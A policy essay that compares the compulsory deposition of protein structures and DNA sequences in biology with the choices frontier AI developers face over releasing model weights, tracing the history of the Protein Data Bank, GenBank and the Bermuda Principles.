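# Scientific data-sharing mandates as precedents for the release of frontier AI models

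## Data deposits and model releases explained

A deposition mandate requires researchers to put their data in a named public database as a condition of publication or funding. Biologists have worked under such rules since the 1980s, when journals and funders began to require them to deposit protein structures and DNA sequences. Many of the rules allowed a delay, a few allowed exemptions, and some findings stayed out of public view for security reasons.

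Companies that build frontier AI models (models at or near the highest capability reached at the time) face similar choices. They can keep a model in house, let people use it over the internet, or publish it for anyone to download. There are few direct precedents for rules about these choices, but biology has several decades of experience with mandatory sharing. How much of that experience applies to AI depends first on what biologists share and what AI developers would have to share.

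### Structures and sequences as data

A protein is a chain of small molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a particular shape. This shape largely determines what the protein does. Solving a structure means working out where the protein's atoms sit. The result, called the atomic coordinates, is a long list in which each line gives one atom's type, its place in the chain and three numbers for its position in space. The earliest structures all came from X-ray crystallography, in which researchers grow a crystal of the protein, pass X-rays through it and record how the rays scatter. The processed measurements, called structure factors, are the evidence for the coordinates, and other crystallographers can use them to check the result.

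The Protein Data Bank is the public archive for these lists. Berman, Vallat and Lawson (2020), in *The data universe of structural biology*, trace it to the 1960s, when data were stored on punched cards and magnetic tape and could be shared only by post. The archive opened in 1971 at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Deposits were voluntary at first, and an early head of the archive wrote to crystallographers to tell them it existed. Journals made deposition a general requirement only after guidelines were issued in 1989. The collection began with seven structures and now holds more than 250,000, according to Feng, Balasubramaniyan and colleagues (2026), in *Protein Data Bank (PDB) Archive*. Partner organisations in several countries run it jointly and update it every week. Berman and colleagues count 900 million file downloads in 2019.

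A DNA sequence is simpler still. It is a string of the letters A, C, G and T, which stand for the four kinds of chemical unit, called bases, that make up the DNA chain. A database record adds notes on the organism and on where the genes lie. GenBank, the sequence database of the US National Institutes of Health, grew out of a collection that Walter Goad set up at Los Alamos in 1979 and took its present name in 1982, according to *Bioinformatic curation and alignment of genotyped hepatitis B virus (HBV) sequence data*. It exchanges data daily with sister databases in Europe and Japan, so a sequence deposited with one becomes available from all of them. GenBank's October 2026 release contained more than 60 trillion bases, according to NCBI, the US centre that runs it.

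According to NCBI's *GenBank Overview*, NCBI places no restrictions on the use or distribution of GenBank data, though some submitters may claim patents or other rights in what they deposited. A submitter may also ask for a hold, which keeps the deposited data hidden from the public until a date the submitter specifies. The hold ends early if the sequence or its reference number appears in print or online.

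### Model weights and the ways to release them

A current AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model gives useful outputs. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model or fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new data to change its behaviour. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reserves the term "open-weight" for models whose weights anyone can download and modify. It prefers this term to "open-source" because many developers publish the weights but withhold the training data and much of the code. Outsiders can use and alter such a model, but they cannot rebuild it from scratch.

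Whatever format they are released in, model weights can write software or explain chemistry for a person who could do neither, whereas the atomic coordinates in a structure file are of little use to someone who knows no chemistry. Developers normally train models to refuse some requests, but anyone with the weights can fine-tune that training away at little cost, as Özcan and colleagues point out, and well-meaning users sometimes weaken it by accident. Developers also can't recall copies of the weights after release.

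There are several options between keeping a model secret and letting anyone download it freely. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels, from fully closed to fully open. The table adapts these levels by combining access through a website with access through a programming interface, since both are hosted, and adding a separate row for approved users.

| Option | What outsiders get | What control the developer keeps |
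|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing, or only an announcement | Full control |
| Hosted access for vetted users | Use of the model, once the developer has approved them | Can monitor, limit or end each user's access |
| Hosted access for the public | Use of the model through a website or programming interface | Can monitor, limit or end access, but knows less about each user |
| Downloadable weights | A copy to run and modify | Licence terms, which are hard to enforce |
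| Fully open release | The weights plus training data, code and documentation | Licence terms at most |

Solaiman's scheme lists staged release as a level of its own, but it is easier to think of as a route through the table, on which the developer widens access by date, by group of users or by evidence of safety. The best-known early case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in steps during 2019. Developers have since used stages of very different lengths. Google gave its Gemini 4 Argon model to partners on 30 September 2026 and to the public on 13 October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The Chinese company Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted model on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot kept to that date. Twelve days is not long for outsiders to look for dangers. Solaiman says that substantial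 research on a system's social effects takes several weeks, sometimes months or years.

A developer may also release a model to only some users. Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to trusted defenders of computer systems because the model could build complete cyberattacks on its own. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the aim was to give these defenders time to find and report flaws in critical software before attackers had a comparable model.

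The release methods in the table differ in security. Hosted access leaves the weights on the developer's own machines, so the developer can cut off a user who breaks the rules. Sending weights to an approved group gives much weaker protection, because any member can pass on a copy. Weights can also leak during a hosted stage. Stability AI planned to host its image generator Stable Diffusion before publishing the weights in 2022, but Solaiman records that the weights leaked twelve days after the hosted release.

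### Who decides, and how far open models trail

Developers mostly decide for themselves how and when to release a model. Solaiman described the field this way in 2023, and in each of the 2026 cases above the company chose its own stages and dates. Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that there was no common standard for judging when an advanced model is safe to publish with open weights, and that safety practice was voluntary and varied between companies. One company can judge a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes an equivalent model after very little testing. Özcan and colleagues give Meta as an example of weak self-regulation, because it released its most advanced models of the time with open weights without publishing an assessment of them against its own safety framework. Licences add little protection. Meta's licence forbade military use, but Özcan and colleagues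 cite allegations that the models were still used for Chinese military purposes.

Any rule that limits the release of weights must also account for the models that are already free to download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag between closed and open-weight models in days. For each major open-weight release, it counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a composite of test results for comparing models over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and 93 days behind by 3 December 2026, because no better open model had appeared in the intervening 29 days. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier releases had similar gaps, from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 to 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025.

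Other measurements agree roughly, though not exactly. The research group Epoch AI lists its own estimates on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page: an average lag of around three months in October 2025 and of four months in May 2026. For cybersecurity, where misuse is an immediate worry, the lag looks longer. Mantell and Stewart report a comparison of October 2026 by Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry, also of Epoch AI, in which the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests, and the comparison came before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an earlier pair of open models and put the cyber gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading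 Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

A fair working figure for the gap between open and closed models is therefore three to seven months, though two things suggest the true gap is larger. Raschka's method counts only models that the public can use, and a developer may have had a stronger one in house for some time. Test scores may also overstate the abilities of open models. Mantell and Stewart write that when Epoch AI gave six models eleven tasks from its own work, the open-weight ones struggled even with the well-defined tasks that suited the best closed models. But the gap can nearly disappear with a different choice of test. Willison noted that on the day of its hosted release, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than all but one closed model on a different Artificial Analysis index.

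The gap is a rough estimate of replacement time, the time until someone else makes an equivalent model freely available. If a rule binds only some developers, holding back their weights keeps a capability scarce for only about that long.

### Earlier comparisons with biology

Writers on AI have turned to biology for guidance before. Whittlestone and Ovadya wrote *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (2019) soon after OpenAI's decision to hold back the full GPT-2 had divided AI researchers. They traced much of the disagreement to differing factual beliefs about how serious the risks are, whether restriction achieves anything if another group will soon build and publish the same thing, and whether much more dangerous systems are close enough to justify preparing now. They also broke "release" into what a developer releases, when, and to whom, and added procedural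 questions such as who takes part in the decision and who pays for the process.

They drew fairly narrowly on biology, pointing to the specialist organisations that sort microorganisms into risk classes and to the boards that review biomedical and behavioural research for risks to human subjects before it starts. They conceded that early review suits AI less well, because much AI research aims at general abilities with many uses.

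*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, 2023) turned practices from several fields into proposals for AI companies. Its main biological precedent was the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a US panel that reviews dual-use findings (results with legitimate uses that could also help someone cause serious harm) and can ask scientists to remove sensitive details. Based on this panel, the paper proposed that each company have a "catastrophic risk review board", with members from its technical safety, governance and security teams, to examine major papers and models before release. It also suggested that AI companies might screen customers, as some makers of synthetic DNA do. The paper acknowledged a weakness in the precedent, since scientists are free to ignore the biosecurity board's recommendations.

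Another of their proposals, "responsive release", resembles a hold, although they did not get it from biology. A team would put a time-stamped finding in a private store and publish it once another team had published something similar, or after a set time. The inspiration was Robert Hooke, the seventeenth-century physicist who first published his law of springs as an anagram to secure credit without revealing the result. Wasil and colleagues admit that somebody would still have to judge when a rival's finding was similar enough.

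Both works draw on biology's restrictions and screening practices, but neither covers the rules that compel release, which biologists had worked under for some thirty years by 2019. This omission matters because those rules contain answers, already tried in practice, to Whittlestone and Ovadya's own questions about content, timing and distribution.

### How to test a precedent

A data-sharing rule that has long worked in biology is not necessarily right for AI. Assessing each precedent means asking what problem the rule solved, what made people comply, and whether AI models present the same problem and the same reasons to comply.

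Crystallographers could once publish a paper about a protein structure and keep the coordinates, which left readers unable to build on the work. Journals were able to make them deposit the coordinates because academic scientists need publications. Outsiders who want to study a closed AI model face a similar problem, since the developer's description is no substitute for access. But journals have little power over a company that earns its money from hosted access, because it can do without publishing articles.

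This mixed answer is still useful to someone drafting a rule for AI. If AI presents the same problem as biology but nobody has the same means of enforcement, the biological rule's design may be worth copying, provided the drafter finds another way to enforce it. The precedent gives no reason to adopt a rule for a problem AI doesn't present, even if the rule would be easy to enforce.

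## How journals made the deposition of protein structures compulsory

Crystallographers founded the Protein Data Bank because they wanted one another's atomic coordinates and had trouble getting them. Helen Berman, one of the founders, recalls in *The Protein Data Bank* (2008) that laboratories exchanged structures on punched cards, one card per atom. Even myoglobin, a small protein, took more than a thousand cards. Berman and two colleagues began discussing a central store at a conference in 1970, and the next year a larger group drew up a petition for one. That summer Walter Hamilton, a chemist at Brookhaven National Laboratory, offered to run it. He arranged a partnership with Olga Kennard, who already kept a database of smaller molecules in England, and the announcement of the data bank appeared in October 1971.

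Nobody had to contribute. A written rule took another eighteen years, and journals needed roughly ten more to apply it dependably.

### Voluntary deposits

Tom Koetzle, who took over the archive after Hamilton died in 1973, wrote to protein crystallographers to tell them about it. When a new structure appeared in print, the archive would also write to or phone the researchers to ask for the coordinates. This was practical because the field was so small that, as Berman writes, it was possible to know virtually everyone in it.

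Demand for the data far exceeded supply. The first newsletter, in 1974, listed 13 structures ready for distribution and four pending. According to a January 1976 report, the archive held 23 structures and had sent 375 data sets from this collection to 31 laboratories in a year.

By 1980, persuasion had brought about seven in ten published protein structures into the archive, with no penalty for refusing. *Collecting Experiments. Making Big Data Biology* (Helliwell, 2022), a review of the historian Bruno Strasser's book of that name, reports that the archive held 145 structures and lacked another 60 that researchers had published. Three quarters of the 145 entries lacked the supporting evidence, the processed X-ray measurements. The 60 missing structures may have mattered more than their number suggests, because a laboratory has most reason to withhold the coordinates that its rivals most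 want.

### The campaign of the 1980s

Protein structures became much easier to solve during the 1980s. Gene cloning let researchers make proteins in quantity, particle accelerators supplied far stronger X-rays, and computer graphics replaced hand-built models. Pictures of proteins became common on the covers of *Nature* and *Science*, and biologists who had never grown a crystal began to want the coordinates behind them. The archive could no longer plausibly rely on asking each author personally for coordinates.

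From about 1982 several committees worked on a policy. The International Union of Crystallography (IUCr), the field's world body, set one up through its commission on large biological molecules, and American crystallographers formed another. Richard Dickerson wrote to colleagues and journals arguing for deposition, as Berman and colleagues recount, and Fred Richards of Yale circulated a petition that drew almost 200 signatures. The signers were probably a large share of the people the rule would bind, since not long before, a year's customers in the field had consisted of 31 laboratories. Agreement still took years. Opponents and supporters argued in journal commentaries and letters, and the committees spent much of their time on when authors should hand over their data.

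The result was the IUCr's one-page *Policy on Publication and the Deposition of Data from Crystallographic Studies* (1989), which says that anyone who publishes a structure should deposit the coordinates and the processed X-ray measurements in the Protein Data Bank at the same time, in machine-readable form. Their paper must state that they have done so. The policy's stated purposes are to allow independent checking of results and to preserve the data for future use.

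Much of the remaining text answers objections. Some crystallographers worried that an early structure would be wrong in its details and that its authors deserved time to finish interpreting it. The policy let authors flag the parts of a structure they thought unreliable. It also matched the deposit to the paper's claims, so authors who described only the path of the protein chain could deposit far fewer positions than authors who discussed individual atoms. Papers purely about methods were exempt, even if their authors had used structural data to develop the method.

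A second complaint concerned labour. About a decade after the debate, Alexander Wlodawer, a crystallographer at the US National Cancer Institute, recalled in an *Open letter* to the union's commission that solving a structure in the 1980s often took years and rarely less than one, and that detailed analysis took more time. Authors who released everything on publication might see a rival make the next discovery from their data. The policy therefore let depositors delay the public release of their data for a limited time. It also directed users to cite the original paper, so that depositors would get credit for later work.

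The drafters thought that protecting authors indefinitely carried "the risk that valuable data will be lost forever". Separating deposit from release let them secure the data immediately while leaving authors a temporary lead. *Deposition and release of macromolecular structural data* (Baker and Saenger, 1999) describes the hold as essentially a compromise. Baker and Saenger were then president of the union and chair of the commission, so this explanation of the rule comes from the institution that made it.

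The rules had no separate clause for companies. Industrial authors could use the same hold as anyone else, and a company that published nothing had no obligation to deposit. In the later 1990s, Wlodawer's letter *Making protein structure coordinates available* still listed the protection of commercially valuable information as one of the two usual reasons for withholding coordinates. Wlodawer thought this might be a fair reason for company-funded research, but never for publicly funded work. Baker and Saenger worried that stricter terms would lead industrial groups to stop publishing or to move to journals that did not require deposition. They argued that a complete database with some entries briefly hidden was more valuable to science than an incomplete one.

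### Funders and journals adopt the policy

The International Union of Crystallography could impose its deposition rules only on its own journals. Its 1989 text recommended that the editors of other journals adopt them. *Immediate Release of Crystallographic Data* (Wlodawer and others, 1998) notes that most other journals then based their policies on these rules.

Pressure also came from a funder, the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), the part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that pays for much basic biology. NIGMS made its grants conditional on sharing structural data, which Berman calls a bold step. It very likely adopted the union's terms. Public Health Service (1992), a notice from NIH's parent agency, mentions that an NIH advisory council had recently affirmed the union's policy out of concern that some crystallographers were slow to share. That council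 was probably the one at NIGMS.

The notice extended the policy to research across the agency. Publicly funded researchers were "expected to submit" coordinates to the appropriate data bank after publication. Anyone who believed they could not comply had to contact the official in charge of their grant promptly and reach an understanding before the next award. The notice set no fine or procedure for punishing a breach. It relied on most academic scientists needing another grant. NIH (1999) confirmed that the agency had applied the union's policy when administering and funding grants, and then withdrew the option of delaying the release of coordinates.

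Journals began requiring deposition at different times. Helliwell writes that by 1990 authors needed proof of deposition before they could publish, but people working in the field at the time describe a slower change. *Nature* and its sister journal *Nature Structural Biology* adopted a conforming policy only in January 1996, according to IUCr's *Coordinating Nature*, and their editors could still decide case by case whether to require deposition.

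When Wlodawer wrote, virtually all the relevant journals subscribed to the union's rules, yet Wlodawer had recently found papers in four of them whose coordinates had not been deposited. Wlodawer complained to all four journals. The editors of *Biochemistry* and *Nature Structural Biology* replied, and the missing coordinates were then deposited. The editors of *Nature* and *Cell* never replied. Wlodawer proposed that the major journals refuse new papers from anyone who had failed to deposit coordinates for an earlier one. Editors could then have penalized authors after publication, as funders already could.

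The weakness of the 1989 policy was its enforcement clause. Editors could comply by printing the authors' statement that they had deposited their data, without checking that it was true. Baker and Saenger reported ten years later that almost all journals required at least the coordinates, but that some still required nothing and others did not check. They recommended that journals withhold final acceptance until the authors supplied the entry code that the archive issues for each deposit. They also urged editors to confirm that the archive held the right data. An entry code takes an author almost no effort to provide and is hard to fake, so requiring one was a large improvement.

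Compliance later became nearly routine. In *Timely deposition of macromolecular structures is necessary for peer review*, Joosten, Soueidan and colleagues (2013) called deviations rare and found that 99.8% of crystal structures submitted to the archive in 2011–2013 came with both the model and the experimental data. That figure leaves out any published structures that were never submitted. But Berman and colleagues also report that virtually all journals that publish such structures now require deposition.

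### Why crystallographers accepted the rule

The committees could write such a short policy partly because the archive already existed. By 1989 it had a working file format, staff who checked entries and nearly two decades of experience. Authors knew where to send their data and in what form. If the union had tried to require deposition in 1971, it would have had to design the archive and the requirement at the same time.

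Crystallographers also stood to gain from each other's compliance. They often solve a new structure by starting from the known structure of a related protein, so the people who produced the data were among its heaviest users. Without a rule, though, a laboratory did best by using other people's coordinates and withholding its own. Under a rule that bound everyone, each laboratory had to share its data but got the whole field's in return. A scientist who had been slow to deposit could therefore still sincerely sign a petition to make deposition compulsory.

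Because the campaign came from within the field, its leaders knew which objections were serious and which data an author could reasonably supply. By 1999, Baker and Saenger could report wide agreement that authors should deposit their data. The argument had shifted to timing, and they found crystallographers still evenly split over whether to abolish the hold.

Consent would have achieved less if journals could not refuse papers and funders could not refuse grants. These penalties reinforced each other. A strict journal acting alone risks losing good papers to a more lenient competitor, whereas a grant condition applies wherever the author publishes. Funders had less influence over companies, which pay for their own research. The industrial authors Baker and Saenger worried about were the group that could most easily do without either a journal or a grant.

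### What the archive became

The archive held 365 structures by 1989, nearly 11,000 by 1999 and more than 160,000 by 2020. The deposition policy accounts for only part of this growth, which had begun to accelerate about two years before the policy appeared. Better laboratory methods would have multiplied the number of structures under any policy.

The rule itself raised the share of published structures that reached the archive. If that share had stayed at its 1980 level, more than 70,000 of today's roughly 250,000 entries would be missing. This rough estimate may be low, since Koetzle's letters depended on a field small enough for everyone to know everyone. The gaps would also have made the collection less reliable for studying proteins as a whole.

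Researchers have used the archive more as it has grown. RCSB PDB, the American partner in running the archive, reports that more than a million published papers have used data from the structures. Berman and colleagues credit the structures with helping researchers discover several new drugs.

The archive's most striking use was in machine learning. AlphaFold 2, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, learned from the archive's structures to predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. It also estimates how reliable each part of its prediction is. Helliwell calls it a game changer. In 2021 researchers had nearly 200,000 experimental structures but billions of sequences. Prediction offered a way to close that gap, which laboratory work could never do.

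The archive's use for structure prediction was partly foreseen. Berman and colleagues write that researchers in the 1960s already recognised how much structural data could help with prediction, and that this interest was one of the reasons for founding the archive. Nobody in 1971 or 1989 could have planned for a neural network that needed the entire collection as training material. The policy served that purpose anyway, because its drafters had asked for the data to be preserved without specifying what they were for.

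This part of the history supports openness in AI, since outsiders may find valuable uses for a model that its developer would never think of. The case is weaker for releasing model weights than for releasing protein coordinates, because weights help an unskilled person far more and their unforeseen uses can include harmful ones.

### Whether AI developers would want such a rule

AI developers could copy some of the conditions that made the 1989 policy work. Public websites already host downloadable weights in standard formats, so developers would have somewhere to deposit theirs if a rule required it. The exchange of benefits would be harder to reproduce.

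Two laboratories that solve different proteins each have something the other lacks, but two general-purpose AI models mostly do the same jobs, so the better one can replace the worse. If a rule made every developer publish its weights, the leading company would receive models weaker than its own, and its competitors would receive its best product. It would also lose income, because other firms could run its model and sell access to it. A crystallographer who deposits coordinates, by contrast, keeps the credit for the discovery and still has a job.

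Developers further back have more to gain from a mandate, because they could study the leader's model, build on it or offer it to their own customers. Several of them, including Moonshot and Z.ai, already publish weights without being required to, so a mandate would change little for them beyond forcing the companies ahead to do the same. A petition from these developers would be rather different from Richards's, whose signatories were asking for an obligation that would burden them too.

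The leading developer might still accept a rule that bound everyone if it expected to fall behind one day, and it would lose little if the delay before release were long enough. Open-weight models trail closed ones by roughly three to seven months, so after a year's delay the leader would often be releasing a model no better than those already available for free. But its competitors would then gain little from the release, so they would have little reason to campaign for the rule. Outside researchers would benefit more, because they can learn even from an old frontier model how its developer trained it to behave.

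Academic AI researchers are the people most likely to ask for compulsory release. They resemble the biologists in the 1980s who wanted coordinates but did not solve structures. Those biologists' demand helped to start the campaign for compulsory deposition, which succeeded because the crystallographers consented. Most academic AI researchers do not build frontier models, so they can demand release but can't consent to it for the companies that do. Those companies are closer to the industrial authors Baker and Saenger worried about.

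Developers may have better reasons to share things other than weights. One company's record of a dangerous failure, or of a method that caught misuse, could help another avoid the same harm, and each company will have records that the others lack. Their position is much closer to that of laboratories with different proteins. Companies would still worry about embarrassment and helping competitors, so a rule might need to allow a delay before release to reassure them. They are more likely to consent, as crystallographers did, to a rule on safety findings than to one on weights. A rule on weights would have to work despite opposition from the companies whose models matter most.

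## How release of DNA sequences became compulsory

At first, no one submitted DNA sequences to GenBank. Its staff looked through journals for sequences printed in the figures and typed them into a computer, and they soon fell behind. *Electronic Data Publishing in GenBank* (Cinkosky, Fickett and colleagues, 1992), an account by people who ran the database, reports that in 1984 a published sequence took more than a year on average to appear in it. One of them, Christian Burks, later told Heller (2012), in *Informed consent statement for Oral History Interviews*, that the lag was between one and a half and two years by the end of the first five-year contract. Some sequences never reached the database because journals were short of space and authors cut the stretches they thought uninteresting.

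### Journals ask for a receipt

In the late 1980s GenBank's staff persuaded journal editors to make authors submit their own sequences to a database before publication. The database would send back an accession number, a short code that identified the entry and served as a receipt, and the journal would ask for evidence of the deposit before printing the paper. Editors had their own reason to agree, since printed sequences filled their pages and were nearly useless to readers without a computer. In 1988 *Nucleic Acids Research* became one of the first journals to make deposition compulsory. By 1992 at least 36 journals had such a rule, according to *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of data sharing in the Human Genome Project (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018).

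By then, GenBank and the other main databases had agreed to share every deposit, as SEQNET's *Common Data Submission Policy* (1988) announced to biologists. Before they agreed, American and European staff argued over what a database entry should contain, according to the historian Hallam Stevens, and Burks spent five weeks at the European database in 1986 working on it. As with protein structures, the archive was running before the journals made its use compulsory.

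The backlog soon cleared. In 1990 GenBank handled ten times as many bases as in 1984, with an average delay of two weeks, and by 1992 about 95% of its data came directly from researchers. The journals' rule was only part of the reason. Burks recalls that the second contract also brought roughly ten times the resources, and the staff had written software that checked incoming entries automatically.

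Few editors wanted to police the rule, Burks says, but most authors complied once it was stated, because they read it just when they wanted a paper accepted. John Maddox, the editor of *Nature*, resisted the rule because he thought compulsory deposition exceeded a journal's authority, and some sequences in *Nature* papers took a year or more to become public. Authors also broke the rule at journals that had it. After a meeting in May 2005, the databases' advisory committee complained in an open letter to editors that some published sequences had no proper accession number and could not be found in any of the databases. *Data Sharing* (Noor, Zimmerman and Teeter, 2006) measured how often this happened, and *GenBank and PubMed* reports the result as 3–20% of articles.

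A journal also cannot require researchers to release data until they send it a paper. That is soon enough for a laboratory sequencing one gene, but a centre sequencing a whole chromosome might work for years before it had a paper to submit, and nobody else could use its data in the meantime.

### Habits from worm genetics

The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003 on public and charitable money, was the first effort to face this problem on a large scale. In 1992, its two American funders, the NIH and the Department of Energy, required laboratories to release maps and sequences within six months of producing them. The funders explained that researchers needed time to check their data, gain some scientific advantage from their work and, in some cases, seek patents. The deadline was generous and met little resistance.

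Four years later the project's leaders cut it to a day. Maxson Jones and colleagues trace that change to the biologists who studied *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a tiny worm. During the 1980s John Sulston in Cambridge, later joined by Robert Waterston in St Louis, built a map of the worm's genome from overlapping DNA fragments. A central laboratory could process fragments in bulk, but it needed the hundred or so other worm laboratories to work out which genes lay on which fragments. They could do this only if they saw the map while it was still growing. Early sharing therefore improved the map and kept laboratories from duplicating work. The central laboratories also refrained from exploiting the data before anyone else could, and a member of the worm project later told colleagues that this had encouraged the others to contribute.

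Even Sulston and Waterston shared only finished sequence until 1993, because their unfinished data contained too many errors for others to build on. Better software then became available for joining fragments and scoring the reliability of each base. In late 1994 Sulston told Waterston that immediate release of everything was a key step in gaining other scientists' trust, and the two began posting unfinished sequence on their own laboratories' sites.

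### The Bermuda Principles

In February 1996 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, gathered about 50 scientists and officials in Bermuda to plan the sequencing of the human genome. Sequencing machines read DNA in short pieces, which software joins into longer stretches called assemblies. Sulston and Waterston proposed that large centres automatically release every assembly of more than 1,000 bases, preferably daily, and send finished sequence to the public databases immediately. A second meeting in 1997 raised the threshold to 2,000 bases and defined finished sequence as having at most one error in 10,000 bases. Guyer (1998), in *Statement on the Rapid Release of Genomic DNA Sequence*, summarises the rule for unfinished data as the release of assemblies of 1,000 to 2,000 bases within 24 hours of generation.

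The published summary is less strict than the rule's reputation suggests. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Policies on Release of Human Genomic Sequence Data* reproduces the summary, which says that centres should release assemblies "as soon as possible" and that some would do so daily. The endorsers included officials and scientists from the Wellcome Trust, the UK Medical Research Council, both American funders, the European Commission and the German and Japanese genome programmes. The principles covered only large centres "funded for the public good", and their stated purpose was to stop those centres from gaining privileged control over human sequence data.

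Coordination took up most of the discussion. With 99% of the genome still unsequenced, the centres needed to know who was working on what. They agreed to register the regions they planned to sequence, and from 1997 a centre could claim only about three times as much as it had released the year before. A centre that withheld its data therefore lost its claim to new regions. Daily release also let everyone see which centres were falling behind, which Elbert Branscomb of the Department of Energy called "punishment by public humiliation".

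Patents were the other large concern. An inventor generally cannot patent something already public, so a sequence posted overnight was much harder for anyone to claim. In 1991 the NIH had applied for patents on fragments of hundreds of genes whose function nobody knew. It later abandoned the applications, but several companies filed similar claims. The drug company Merck, however, feared that broad patents on barely understood genes would obstruct its own research, so it paid for Waterston's laboratory to publish gene fragments within 48 hours. By August 1995 the laboratory had released about 163,000 of them.

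Competition from private companies gave the public project's supporters more reason to value its openness. In the early 1990s an American entrepreneur, Frederick Bourke, offered to pay Sulston and Waterston to sequence the human genome for a private firm. The wish to keep the sequence public helped secure funding from the Wellcome Trust. When the company Celera set out in 1998 to finish first and sell access, the public project's defenders could point to scientists around the world who were already using the public data.

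Some of the field's leading figures objected, mostly over data quality. Maynard Olson, who had mapped the yeast genome, boycotted the 1996 meeting and afterwards wrote to Waterston that no scientist should have to release raw data in real time. He later said that a laboratory needed more than a day to tell whether its machine was working properly. Craig Venter and Mark Adams, then at a non-profit sequencing institute, argued in *Science* that nightly release suited certain centres but should not be compulsory for the rest. Delegates at the meeting pointed out that other genome projects managed well enough with delays of 30 days or three months.

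The critics were largely right about the 24-hour deadline. Sulston's own centre was posting its data weekly in January 1996, a month before the meeting, and in 1997 some centres were still releasing theirs only every three months. Maxson Jones and colleagues conclude that the project seldom, if ever, needed daily release to reach its goals, and that release before publication was the more important result. The daily standard worked as a target because it gave funders something definite to ask for, and they tolerated laboratories that missed it for technical reasons.

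### From a show of hands to a condition of funding

The delegates in Bermuda voted as individuals, and most could not commit their governments. Official reports called the vote unanimous, though Olson doubted that there was even a majority. The result soon mattered little, because the two largest funders made release a condition of their grants in 1996. The Wellcome Trust attached the principles to its human sequencing grants. On 9 April the NIH's genome centre, under Francis Collins, required release "as rapidly as possible" from its pilot grantees, without specifying 24 hours. Together the NIH and the Trust paid for about 90% of the project's human sequencing, so a laboratory that disliked the rule had few other sources of funding.

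Guyer reports that most of the project's funders had adopted rapid-release policies by 1998. The Department of Energy complied without issuing a formal policy. That year's Bermuda meeting called for rapid release of every organism's genome. The meeting's statement was not binding on any agency, but later that year the project applied it to all its own organisms.

The US Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 limited what the NIH could demand, because it gives universities and small businesses the first right to patent inventions they make with federal money. The NIH could have sought a formal exception for genome sequences, but never did. Instead it warned grantees that raw sequence was unsuitable for patenting, said it would monitor their patent filings, and relied on the release condition. This appears to have worked, since Maxson Jones and colleagues found no sign that the centres patented raw sequence.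 A funder may therefore be able to decide when a result becomes public even if it cannot decide who owns it.

### Obstacles in Germany, Japan and France

The patent problem was more serious outside the United States. An American inventor could publish a discovery and still apply for a patent up to a year later, but many other countries did not allow this. Daily release could therefore prevent a European laboratory from patenting a gene whose medical use it was about to demonstrate.

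Germany's research ministry had designed its programme with this in mind. Laboratories deposited their data in a national database and could keep them confidential for up to six months. A group of eight drug and chemical companies then had access for three months before the data became public. In return, the companies paid for a patenting and licensing agency, but not for any sequencing. In March 1997 Collins and his counterpart at the Department of Energy wrote to the ministry that a country with such restrictions was, by definition, not taking part in the Human Genome Project. André Rosenthal, who led the German sequencing groups, threatened to turn down a grant of nearly DM20 million unless he could publish immediately. By the 1998 meeting the ministry had lifted the restriction for the sequencing groups, but it kept the restriction for its other genome laboratories until 2004. The ministry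 later told the historians that it could not trace any patent to the companies' early access.

In 1998, Japan's science agency still reviewed finished sequences before allowing their release, which could delay it by up to six months. After another stern letter, the agency reached an unwritten understanding with Yoshiyuki Sakaki, the head of Japanese sequencing, that he could release data as a member of the international project. Two other teams finished their grants under the old terms. In France, the new national sequencing centre followed the principles from the start in its own work but had less control over projects it shared with other laboratories. China joined in 1999, on condition that its funders accept daily release.

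Each country accommodated the genome project without having to rewrite its patent law or its general policy on commercial research. Countries did this because their scientists wanted to stay in the project. That pressure depended on there being a single prestigious project that others could exclude them from.

### Later policies: wider scope, longer deadlines

The project's success encouraged the Wellcome Trust and the NIH to ask for early release elsewhere. Two later meetings extended the idea, and two NIH policies then set requirements for much larger groups of researchers.

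| Policy | What it covers | Deadline for release |
|---|---|---|
| Fort Lauderdale agreement, 2003 | Projects whose main purpose is to build a resource for other scientists | Before publication; still 24 hours for sequence assemblies |
| Toronto statement, 2009 | Large reference datasets of many kinds, including data on proteins | Before publication |
| NIH genomic data sharing policy, 2014 | NIH-funded studies that produce genomic data on a large scale | Human data: up to six months after submission; other data: by publication |
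| NIH data management and sharing policy, 2023 | All NIH-funded research that produces scientific data | By publication or the end of the grant, whichever comes first |

The Fort Lauderdale meeting, which the Wellcome Trust convened, settled which projects should have to release data early. It called them "community resource projects" and gave duties to funders, data producers and data users. Users were to leave the producers a fair chance to publish the first overall analysis, an arrangement known as a use embargo. The Toronto meeting extended the approach beyond genomics and asked producers to announce their plans in advance. As of 2026, both agreements are binding only where a funder or research consortium has written their terms into its own rules.

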